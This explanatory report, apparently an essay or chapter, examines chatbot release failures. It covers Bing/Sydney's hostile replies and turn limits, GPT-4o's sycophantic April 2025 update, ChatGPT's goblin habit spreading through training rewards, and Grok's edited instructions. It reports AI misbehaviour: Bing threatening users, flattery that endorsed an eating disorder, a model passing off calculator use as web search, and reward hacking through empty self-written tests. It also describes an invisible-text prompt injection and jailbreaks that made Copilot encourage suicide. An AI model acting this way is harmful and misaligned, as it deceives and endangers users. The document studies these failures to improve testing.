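The limit of 17 February allowed users five messages per chat and 50 a day, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. After the fifth reply, users had to start a new topic, which removed the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft said in its announcement that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

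Those figures show that the limit would inconvenience few people who were searching for something, but not that five turns were safe. Microsoft had reported problems from about the fifteenth question, so it presumably chose five to leave a wide margin.

Some of the worst replies came well within five turns, so a five-turn limit would not have prevented them. The bot's threat to von Hagen came in a reply that began "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the system prompt reserved for the start of a conversation. In another exchange that Willison reproduced, a user asked whether the bot could remember their previous session. By the fourth message in the screenshots, the bot wrote that it felt "sad and scared", and after the fifth it asked why it had to be Bing Search.

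Microsoft therefore also restricted what the bot would discuss. When users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, it now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. The company changed the system prompt too, so that the bot would end a conversation when it disagreed with the user. This was crude, since the bot could end a conversation because a user had corrected a factual error, but it stopped arguments like the one about Avatar before they escalated.

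Many users were furious, calling the bot useless and saying Microsoft had "lobotomised" it. Some believed it had been sentient. Willison, who gained access only after the restrictions, found even the reduced version "really good" because it could search the web and combine the results. The limit hurt people who wanted entertainment or company far more than people who wanted information.

Microsoft began to loosen the limit after four days, to six turns a session and 60 a day, and over the following months raised it in steps to 30 turns a session and 300 a day. The new session limit was twice the length at which the company had first reported trouble. Either its other changes had made long sessions safer, or it had decided to accept some risk. Microsoft was changing Bing daily during the preview. It kept a limit in place while it looked for other ways to deal with what it now called "conversational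 drift".

Microsoft could introduce the turn limit quickly because it required no retraining, and it left most searches unaffected. Turns could also be counted exactly, whereas a filter for hostile replies would have had to recognise every form of hostility. But the same model remained in use, and people who wanted Sydney back found ways to reach it. The technologist Cristiano Giardina built a website called Bring Sydney Back, with instructions in invisible text that overrode the system prompt when Bing read the page. No turn limit could have prevented this, because it worked on the first turn.

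In February 2024 users circulated prompts that made the bot, by then called Copilot, threaten people and encourage suicide. Microsoft replied that the prompts were deliberate attempts to bypass its safety filters and that people using the service as intended would not see such responses. This distinction was reasonable for most users, but less so for someone already thinking about suicide who copied such a prompt out of curiosity. In August 2024, a year and a half after introducing the limit, the company removed the setting through which users could still reach the old model.

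The persona persisted even after the old model's removal. That same month, a Twitter user showed that Llama 3.1, a Meta model with downloadable weights, could imitate Sydney and produce a rant about Roose, presumably because its training data included text about Sydney.

### Whether the preview did its job

Microsoft executives argued that the preview had worked as intended. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose he was glad the conversation was happening in the open and that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, had told Axios that nobody could build the perfect product in a lab and that it had to be tested with people. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the company expected mistakes during the preview and needed the feedback to improve the models.

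This approach had several advantages. The waiting list kept the number of users down, and requiring them to sign in discouraged abuse and let Microsoft act against it. The bot answered people privately, so it could not insult thousands of strangers in public as Tay had. Microsoft limited the length of conversations ten days after the launch, while many people were still waiting for access, so they avoided the worst of the failures in long conversations.

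NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommended that companies keep generative AI products in the lab until they had fully tested them and made them safe. Taken literally, this would prevent almost any release, since testing cannot show that a chatbot will never say something objectionable. Matsakis made the more modest demand that companies disclose a misbehaving chatbot's shortcomings and how they had made it, and she did not think they had to take down every one. Microsoft had not initially told the public about the trial in India.

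Scott's claim about the lab is doubtful. Roose's conversation took two hours. A hundred paid testers, each chatting for two hours about anything except search, would have taken 200 working hours, which is very little for a company of Microsoft's size. Simulated users could have continued for 50 turns at even lower cost. Either method would probably have exposed the fault if someone had read the ends of the conversations and had a category for labelling hostility. The comparison of the cases addresses how many long sessions such a test needs.

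Scott was right that live users can find what testers miss, but users in India had already done so in November. The preview expanded a release that was already in use, so Microsoft needed to ask what those users had reported before widening it. Microsoft went on to open the bot to people in more than 169 countries while the executive responsible still believed nobody had complained.

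## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: favourable tests and a flattering model

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model praised foolish plans, confirmed people's doubts and fuelled their anger. This fault is called sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their own interests. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after the release started.

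Bing Chat's 71% approval rating had masked its hostility in long conversations. OpenAI relied on user approval far more heavily than Microsoft had. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the new GPT-4o and to test it, and launched the model because test users liked it.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on a Thursday and completed it the next day. It expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it gave users no advance notice and said little about it in its release notes. On Friday its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*.

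Complaints began at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told by ChatGPT that the idea "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a more worrying exchange, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

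OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Staff edited the system prompt that night and began a 24-hour rollback on Monday, restoring the old version for free users before paying users.

These two days of monitoring began only after everyone had the new version. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users beforehand, but the rollout took about a day, which left the company little time to stop it if the first recipients complained.

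There had also been a warning in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails concerned earlier versions, so the trouble had started before the April update. OpenAI could not tell how common such conversations were, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of psychological distress.

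### How thumbs-up ratings changed the training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately and then combined them. They first trained the model to imitate good replies, then used reinforcement learning to favour replies that scored well on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe or liked by users. The weight of each signal in the total score shapes the model's behaviour.

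The April update combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

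An invented example shows how that can happen. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model writes two replies, a candid one that points out the flaw and a flattering one that praises the plan. The candid reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal, and the flattering one scores 6. Users would rate the candid reply 4 and the flattering one 8. Engineers are considering two changes. One adds user ratings as a signal with 30% of the total weight. The other lets the model use its memory, so that the flattering reply can mention the user's past successes, which raises its user rating to 9 and changes nothing else.

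| Version | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 8.0 | 6.0 | Candid |
| Memory added | 8.0 | 6.0 | Candid |
| User ratings added | 6.8 | 6.6 | Candid |
| Both added | 6.8 | 6.9 | Flattering |

With the ratings added but not memory, the candid reply scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8, and the flattering reply scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6. Adding memory as well raises the flattering reply to 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9. Engineers who tested each change separately would have seen the candid reply win both times. In the combined version, the candid reply still leads by two points on the main signal, but that lead no longer outweighs the flattering reply's advantage in the ratings. Training repeats such comparisons over many prompts, so even a narrow lead can change how the model usually answers.

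It is unclear how closely the real case resembled this example. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations but has no evidence that it does so in general. The company did not publish the weights or explain what the main signal measured. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, more simply, that the training had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings in this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. Meta had already found with BlenderBot 3 that free clicks were a less accurate guide to good replies than a much smaller number of paid judgements. A click also records only what users think when they read the reply. A user praised for a bad business plan may click thumbs-up immediately and lose money months later. OpenAI conceded in its first explanation, on 29 April, that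 it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### What each review stage showed

OpenAI put the update through its normal review before launch. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results mostly looked good, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as models mirroring users' views and people becoming emotionally reliant on chatbots, but had not made this research part of the review.

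OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with users who wanted help to cause harm, and also included questions on subjects such as suicide and health. They were unlikely to expose the model's flattery, because a user who wants praise for a bad idea isn't trying to cause harm. OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products, which did not include a personality update.

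OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy without new research, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and Steven Adler, who once led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour went against its stated goals. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler wrote that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and so did not know that the model was flattering people.

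The A/B tests were favourable too. OpenAI had produced many candidate versions and tried the best few on users. One, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day, according to four employees.

Only the hands-on testing raised concerns. OpenAI's experts talk to each new model at length before a launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that HH felt slightly off.

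### Why approval could not reveal the fault

The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. If people like flattery, all of these figures can improve as a model becomes more flattering. Testing with more users does not help, because it only measures the same preference more precisely. Bing's hostile replies should have lowered its approval at least slightly, so a large enough test could in principle have detected the drop, whereas GPT-4o's flattery may well have raised its score.

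Ratings were an especially weak check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model to raise them. Higher approval showed that the training had worked, but not whether approval was a good target.

Counting how many people return each day has a similar weakness. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But a company that measures satisfaction by return visits will count these people among its most satisfied customers.

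As with Bing's hostility, a company has to count sycophantic replies directly. In a passage Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic described using an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude pushed back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A low average can therefore hide a serious problem with particular subjects.

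Users' liking for flattery has limits. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of choices drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices. Some participants could discuss a choice with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less keen to use it again.

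This result may not conflict with OpenAI's A/B tests, because an A/B test compares whole versions. Users may have preferred HH for its better memory or fresher knowledge and put up with the flattery. Or they may have enjoyed a small amount of praise and tired of it later. The sycophantic version wins the test in both cases, and approval ratings can't show which explanation is right.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also suggests that ordinary levels of flattery do limited damage to everyday decisions. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for what the participant was already inclined to do than against it. Even so, people with opposite inclinations ended up closer together if they talked to it than if they had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected them to move further apart. The participants seem to have used the information in the advice while allowing for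 its bias. Someone in a mental health crisis may be much less able to do that, but the experiment did not test this.

### The decision to launch

The update had good test results, and OpenAI launched it even though some of its experts disliked the way it talked. On 2 May, the company called this decision "the wrong call". It wrote that the experts had noticed a blind spot in its other tests and that it should have paid closer attention.

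The decision was more defensible at the time than it looks now. Expert testers may have different tastes from the public, and a company that let every uneasy tester block a release would release very little. Engineers also couldn't tell from "slightly off" what to repair. But OpenAI could have found out what the testers meant with little effort, by collecting the replies that bothered them and having graders count similar replies in the two groups of the A/B test. This would probably have taken days, and the change to ChatGPT's personality was not urgent.

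Accounts differ on how vague the objection was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone complained more specifically that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed the problem among themselves but it never appeared under that name in the formal review. But if the people who decided on the launch had seen the specific complaint, they overruled a correct diagnosis.

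Willison compared OpenAI's second explanation to a good report on a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argued that the problem lay partly in the training method and partly in the lack of openness about the release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* called the release premature and contrasted the missing sycophancy test with OpenAI's public promises about safety.

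### The version that came back

The rollback removed HH, but the replacement was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and programming. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says OpenAI restored a version from November 2024 instead, but the March version fits better with OpenAI's statement that it had restored the previous version.

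OpenAI could have rolled the model back fully, but judged that it would lose too much by doing so. Each update combined many changes, so removing the unwanted personality would also have removed the improvements in mathematics. The company adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in use, though it later noted that prompts affect a model's replies less than further training does.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update cannot account for most of this harm, because it was in general use for only a few days, while many of the conversations went on for weeks or months during the spring and summer. The cases suggest that the versions before and after the update were also dangerous for some people.

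Independent measurements of HH are scarce, partly because it was available only briefly. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Tim Duffy published a test called syco-bench almost immediately. Later research mostly compares GPT-4o with GPT-5, which replaced it as the default in August 2025, distressing some users who felt they had lost a friend. An independent audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the ChatGPT interface but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

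### Which promises OpenAI kept

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would announce small updates along with their known limitations and, in some cases, let volunteers try a new version in an "alpha" phase. Three days earlier, it had promised users a choice of personalities.

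Within about three months, OpenAI introduced a test for sycophancy, which the April tests had not measured. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public description of the model and its safety tests, the company scored replies to a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

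OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with HH, so these results don't show how bad the withdrawn update was. OpenAI also published only the percentage decrease. A 69% fall would leave about 3% of replies sycophantic if GPT-4o's rate was 10%, but more than 12% if it was 40%. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. A model can learn to score well with a particular grader without becoming more candid in ways that grader doesn't measure, so the independent audit is a valuable check.

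Later system cards have replaced this score with related measurements. In October 2025 OpenAI published tests for signs of mental health crises and for emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The following month it confirmed that both were part of its standard review before release. It has since added simulated conversations in which a program plays a difficult user over many turns. But the safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) include no sycophancy score, and the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update of ChatGPT's default models, list none. OpenAI may still run the test internally. The emotional reliance test is not a full substitute for it, because a model can praise a hopeless business plan without making the user dependent on the model.

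OpenAI has become more open about small updates. After GPT-5's release, it announced that it was making the model slightly warmer, with phrases such as "Good question", and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, on OpenAI's forum, a programmer quoted the announcement and complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it had not before. In 2026 OpenAI reported separate safety scores for the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant. Users can also choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". OpenAI does not appear to have reported publicly on an opt-in alpha phase for a personality update.

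Outsiders cannot easily check whether behavioural problems now block launches, because a company seldom announces versions it decides not to release. They can see some versions that were released despite a worse result. For example, GPT-5.1 Instant's score for avoiding emotional reliance fell from 0.986 to 0.945, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features*. If the score is the share of acceptable replies, the share of unacceptable ones almost quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

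The August 2026 update resembles the April 2025 decision more closely. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its replacements. Unacceptable replies tripled, and OpenAI called the decline statistically significant. It launched the model anyway because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would continue monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

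OpenAI again gave more weight to results from live users than to a warning from another test, but this time it looked for harmful replies in the live experiments instead of counting approval. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, so their error rates do not apply to ordinary use. But dangerous conversations about self-harm are rare, and a small live experiment can easily contain too few to show a threefold increase. OpenAI did not give the experiment's size when it explained the result.

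OpenAI still has commercial reasons to value users' approval. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

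## ChatGPT's talk of goblins, 2025 and 2026: a habit that passed from one model to the next

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors much more often. The habit was nearly harmless, but it grew in later models, and OpenAI did not find the cause until 2026. By then, rolling back to a recent version would not have removed the habit, because recent versions had it too and the text OpenAI was using to train the next model also contained these metaphors.

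### Two investigations

Users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched, and "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can still be rare after such an increase, and the company did not find the numbers especially alarming.

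A larger rise followed a few months later with GPT-5.4, and this time users noticed it too. A second analysis found that the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", a ChatGPT personality setting whose system prompt told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, which made goblins about 78 times as common per reply under Nerdy as elsewhere. The Nerdy prompt could not explain the other third of the mentions, which came from users who had not chosen the setting.

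### How a reward for one setting affected the others

OpenAI had used a separate reward signal to train its models to adopt the Nerdy personality. To find out what that signal favoured, staff used Codex, the company's programming agent, to compare the model's replies to the same task during training. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to replies without either word. OpenAI had intended to encourage playful language and did not know that it was also rewarding mentions of creatures.

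Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with an equation from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the share of replies that have some trait, and ΔT is the change in that share after one step of training. For each reply, s is 1 if it has the trait and 0 if not, and ω is the factor by which the step changed the reply's probability. The covariance is positive if ω is higher on average for replies with the trait than for the rest. The trait then becomes more common, even if it did not contribute to the reward. Small gains compound over many steps. If 2% of replies mention goblins and each step raises the odds of a mention by 10%, the share reaches about 12% after 20 steps.

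This explains why ChatGPT mentioned goblins more often under the Nerdy personality. The habit spread beyond Nerdy because all of ChatGPT's personality settings used the same model, so training that made goblins more likely after one system prompt also changed the weights that produced replies after every other prompt. When OpenAI tracked the habit during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For example, if the rate with the Nerdy prompt tripled from 1 in 100 replies to 3 in 100, the rate without it might have tripled from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000.

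OpenAI did not report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward, which would have been stronger evidence. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a controlled experiment on two small open models. They trained each model on replies that mentioned goblins under one system prompt, then tested it under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and 50.5% under the others.

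Other training prompts confined the habit much better. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's real Nerdy prompt, the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under other prompts. This seems to contradict OpenAI's account, but Zhao and colleagues also found that a habit spreads more easily if the model has already learned it. A fresh model trained on goblins under a persona prompt mentioned them in 0.4% of replies under other prompts. In a model that had already learned the habit without any system prompt, the same persona training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. If large models behave in the same way, a reward limited to Nerdy could have strengthened the habit everywhere once the model had begun to acquire it.

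### How the habit reached the next model

OpenAI reuses some of the replies its models write during training as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The company described a feedback loop in which the reward made playful replies with creatures more common, some of these replies became fine-tuning examples, and training on them made the model more likely to mention creatures again. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become a habit, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy setting with GPT-5.5, yet this model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

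Imitation alone may not make a habit grow. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly trained a fresh model on the previous model's outputs. The trait they studied seldom became stronger, and when it did, repeating the process with different random numbers usually removed the effect. Each model copied its predecessor imperfectly, so the trait tended to fade. It could grow when the researchers instead kept training the same model to prefer some replies to others. Training on reused replies therefore probably passed the goblin habit to GPT-5.5, while the reward probably did more to increase it. OpenAI has not published a test that separates the two effects.

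### What each remedy reached

| Remedy | Timing | What it reached | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy setting | Mid-March 2026 | Live replies from GPT-5.4, in which mentions fell | The habit in the model's weights |
| Removing the reward | Once OpenAI knew the cause | Later training | Models already trained, and much or all of GPT-5.5's training |
| Filtering creature words from training data | Once OpenAI knew the cause | Examples for later training | The same models, and any trace of the habit in examples without those words |
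| Instruction in the Codex system prompt | During tests of GPT-5.5, before its release | GPT-5.5 in Codex | GPT-5.5 everywhere else |

OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Employees who tried the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and to mitigate the problem the company added an instruction to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison (2026) quoted the instruction on 28 April. It appeared twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. Outsiders found it because OpenAI had published the code of Codex's command-line version. OpenAI explained the instruction a day after Willison's post and gave users a command for removing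 it.

The instruction had no effect outside Codex. Arena, a website where people compare models, posted a chart of creature words in the replies of successive GPT models and noted that its own service did not give GPT-5.5 the instruction. The blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* appeared in the days before OpenAI's explanation. A commenter there said they had asked GPT-5.5 on the web for a wry sense of humour and later told it they liked its mention of goblins. After that, goblins and tiny hats appeared in every other turn.

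An instruction may also suppress a trained habit only partly. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests and then told it in the system prompt to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model had accepted none. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found something similar when two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus reviewed the same scientific papers. Both were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, but the older version still accepted 92% and the newer one 12%.

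Filtering words from the training data can also fail because a trait can pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a model prompted to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. The paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, so the effect may not occur in the full training of a commercial model.

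### Drift from version to version

If the current version of a chatbot already has a bad habit, a canary release or an A/B test shows only how much worse the new one is. Suppose a company halts any release that mentions goblins more than twice as often as its predecessor, and each new version mentions them 80% more often. Every version passes, but after four releases mentions of goblins are more than ten times as common as at the start. If the company had compared each version with the original, it would have halted the second release, when mentions were 3.2 times as common.

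Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that keeps updating a diagnostic program. The updates alternated between making the program worse at detecting illness and making it worse at clearing healthy people. Each one made it 2.5 percentage points worse at one task and 1.25 points better at the other. A regulator who allowed a loss of up to five points against the last approved version could accept every update. After 20 updates, the program would be 12.5 points worse at both tasks.

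Rules that compared each update with all previously approved versions limited the decline. In another simulation, the program improved for a while and then got worse. Comparing updates only with the first version worked badly there, because the regulator could approve updates that lost the earlier gains. A chatbot company would likewise need to keep several old versions, or at least their replies to a fixed set of prompts, for comparison.

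OpenAI wrote that the goblins "crept in subtly", but its own figures only partly support this. A 175% rise in one release is a large jump, and anyone who had counted the word before GPT-5.1's launch could have seen it. Nobody had a reason to count it then, and by the time OpenAI did, in November, the model was public. The company judged the habit harmless, so the count revealed the rise but not its cause, and OpenAI kept training with the same reward. There is a stronger case for comparing the later models with those from several releases earlier, because their immediate predecessors already had the habit.

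Other changes between versions are large enough to show up in an ordinary comparison. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness and found that scores changed by an average of eight percentage points, with nearly half of the changes for the worse. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had become worse at telling users truthfully what it had done and at asking permission before acting (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, citing The Wall Street Journal). OpenAI was looking for both of these faults, but it had not been looking for a habit of mentioning goblins.

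Habits that nobody has thought of are also hard to find. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, the months in which the talk of goblins spread. OpenAI tracked 20 categories of misconduct and forbidden content. It also searched for new forms of misalignment and found one, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search. Talk of goblins was not misconduct, so it fell outside the audit. OpenAI notes that the same method could measure any property of the replies. A program could compare the frequency of every word in two sets of replies, but someone would still have to separate the tics from words that had become common for good reasons, as OpenAI did with the word "frog".

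Short tests can miss the habit even when the tester knows what to look for. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post, describes about an hour of simple questions that drew hardly any goblins from GPT-5.5. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, the model answered "giraffe" every time, but a one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor. The post concluded that training on human feedback was a less likely cause, shortly before OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward. Published studies of drift have a related problem, since none of those reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) states how small a change it could have detected.

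### Whether a harmful habit could spread the same way

OpenAI's evidence concerns a few odd words. It is an inference that a harmful trait could spread the same way, from a reward under one setting to all settings and then into the next model. *the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likens the case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal with catastrophic results. It concedes that the catastrophe also requires autonomous goals and a drive to acquire resources, neither of which was involved in the goblin case.

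Experiments support the individual steps better than the whole sequence. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for solving programming problems but let it write its own test, so an empty test earned full marks. Before training, the model never cheated this way. After training under a prompt for expert programmers, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers, and under a prompt telling it not to exploit the reward, it still cheated in 53.6%.

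Soubki and colleagues trained very small models on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, five of nine models followed almost every wrong suggestion. None did so when the suggestions had usually been wrong. Soubki and colleagues advise developers to track unwanted traits throughout training instead of testing only the finished model. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, can make a model misbehave in many others.

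However, harmful traits do not always grow. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained 108 open models with implanted faults to answer related questions consistently. This generally reduced cheating for reward but increased sycophancy. Good habits can spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios and found improvements well beyond the areas trained on.

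Sycophancy is probably the most plausible harmful counterpart to the goblin habit. OpenAI had already strengthened it by accident in GPT-4o with a reward based on user ratings, and users may be slower to report flattery than an out-of-place mention of goblins.

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to confine a habit during training. While the model learned under one prompt, they penalised it for departing from its original replies when it had no system prompt. Cheating on the programming problems fell to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. In one of the goblin experiments, mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%. But the penalty preserves whatever the original model did, so it would also preserve a habit of mentioning goblins that the model already had.

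## Grok, 2025 and 2026: changed instructions, public replies and national blocks

Grok's problems in 2025 mostly came from outside the model. According to xAI, which makes Grok, they began when somebody changed the bot's instructions. ChatGPT's talk of goblins, by contrast, came from the model's weights, so a prompt instruction could suppress it but not remove it.

xAI, founded by Elon Musk, launched Grok in November 2023 and built it into X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also controls. Users can write "@grok" in a post, and the bot answers with a short public post of its own. Anyone reading the thread can see a bad reply, as they could with Tay in 2016. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, and now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

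Around the turn of 2026, users had Grok undress real people in photographs, with an image tool that xAI had deliberately opened to everyone. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and regulators elsewhere began investigations that are still open.

### The edits of February and May 2025

In February 2025, users asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation on X, and the reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line believing it would help, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out. One employee was thus able to change the bot's answers for everyone, and users were the first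 to object.

Removing the line did not fully restore the earlier answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The article suggests that other controls, such as further training, were responsible. A new model version or different search results could also have had this effect, and comparing the old and new prompts would not have revealed any of these causes. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody called for more openness about such controls.

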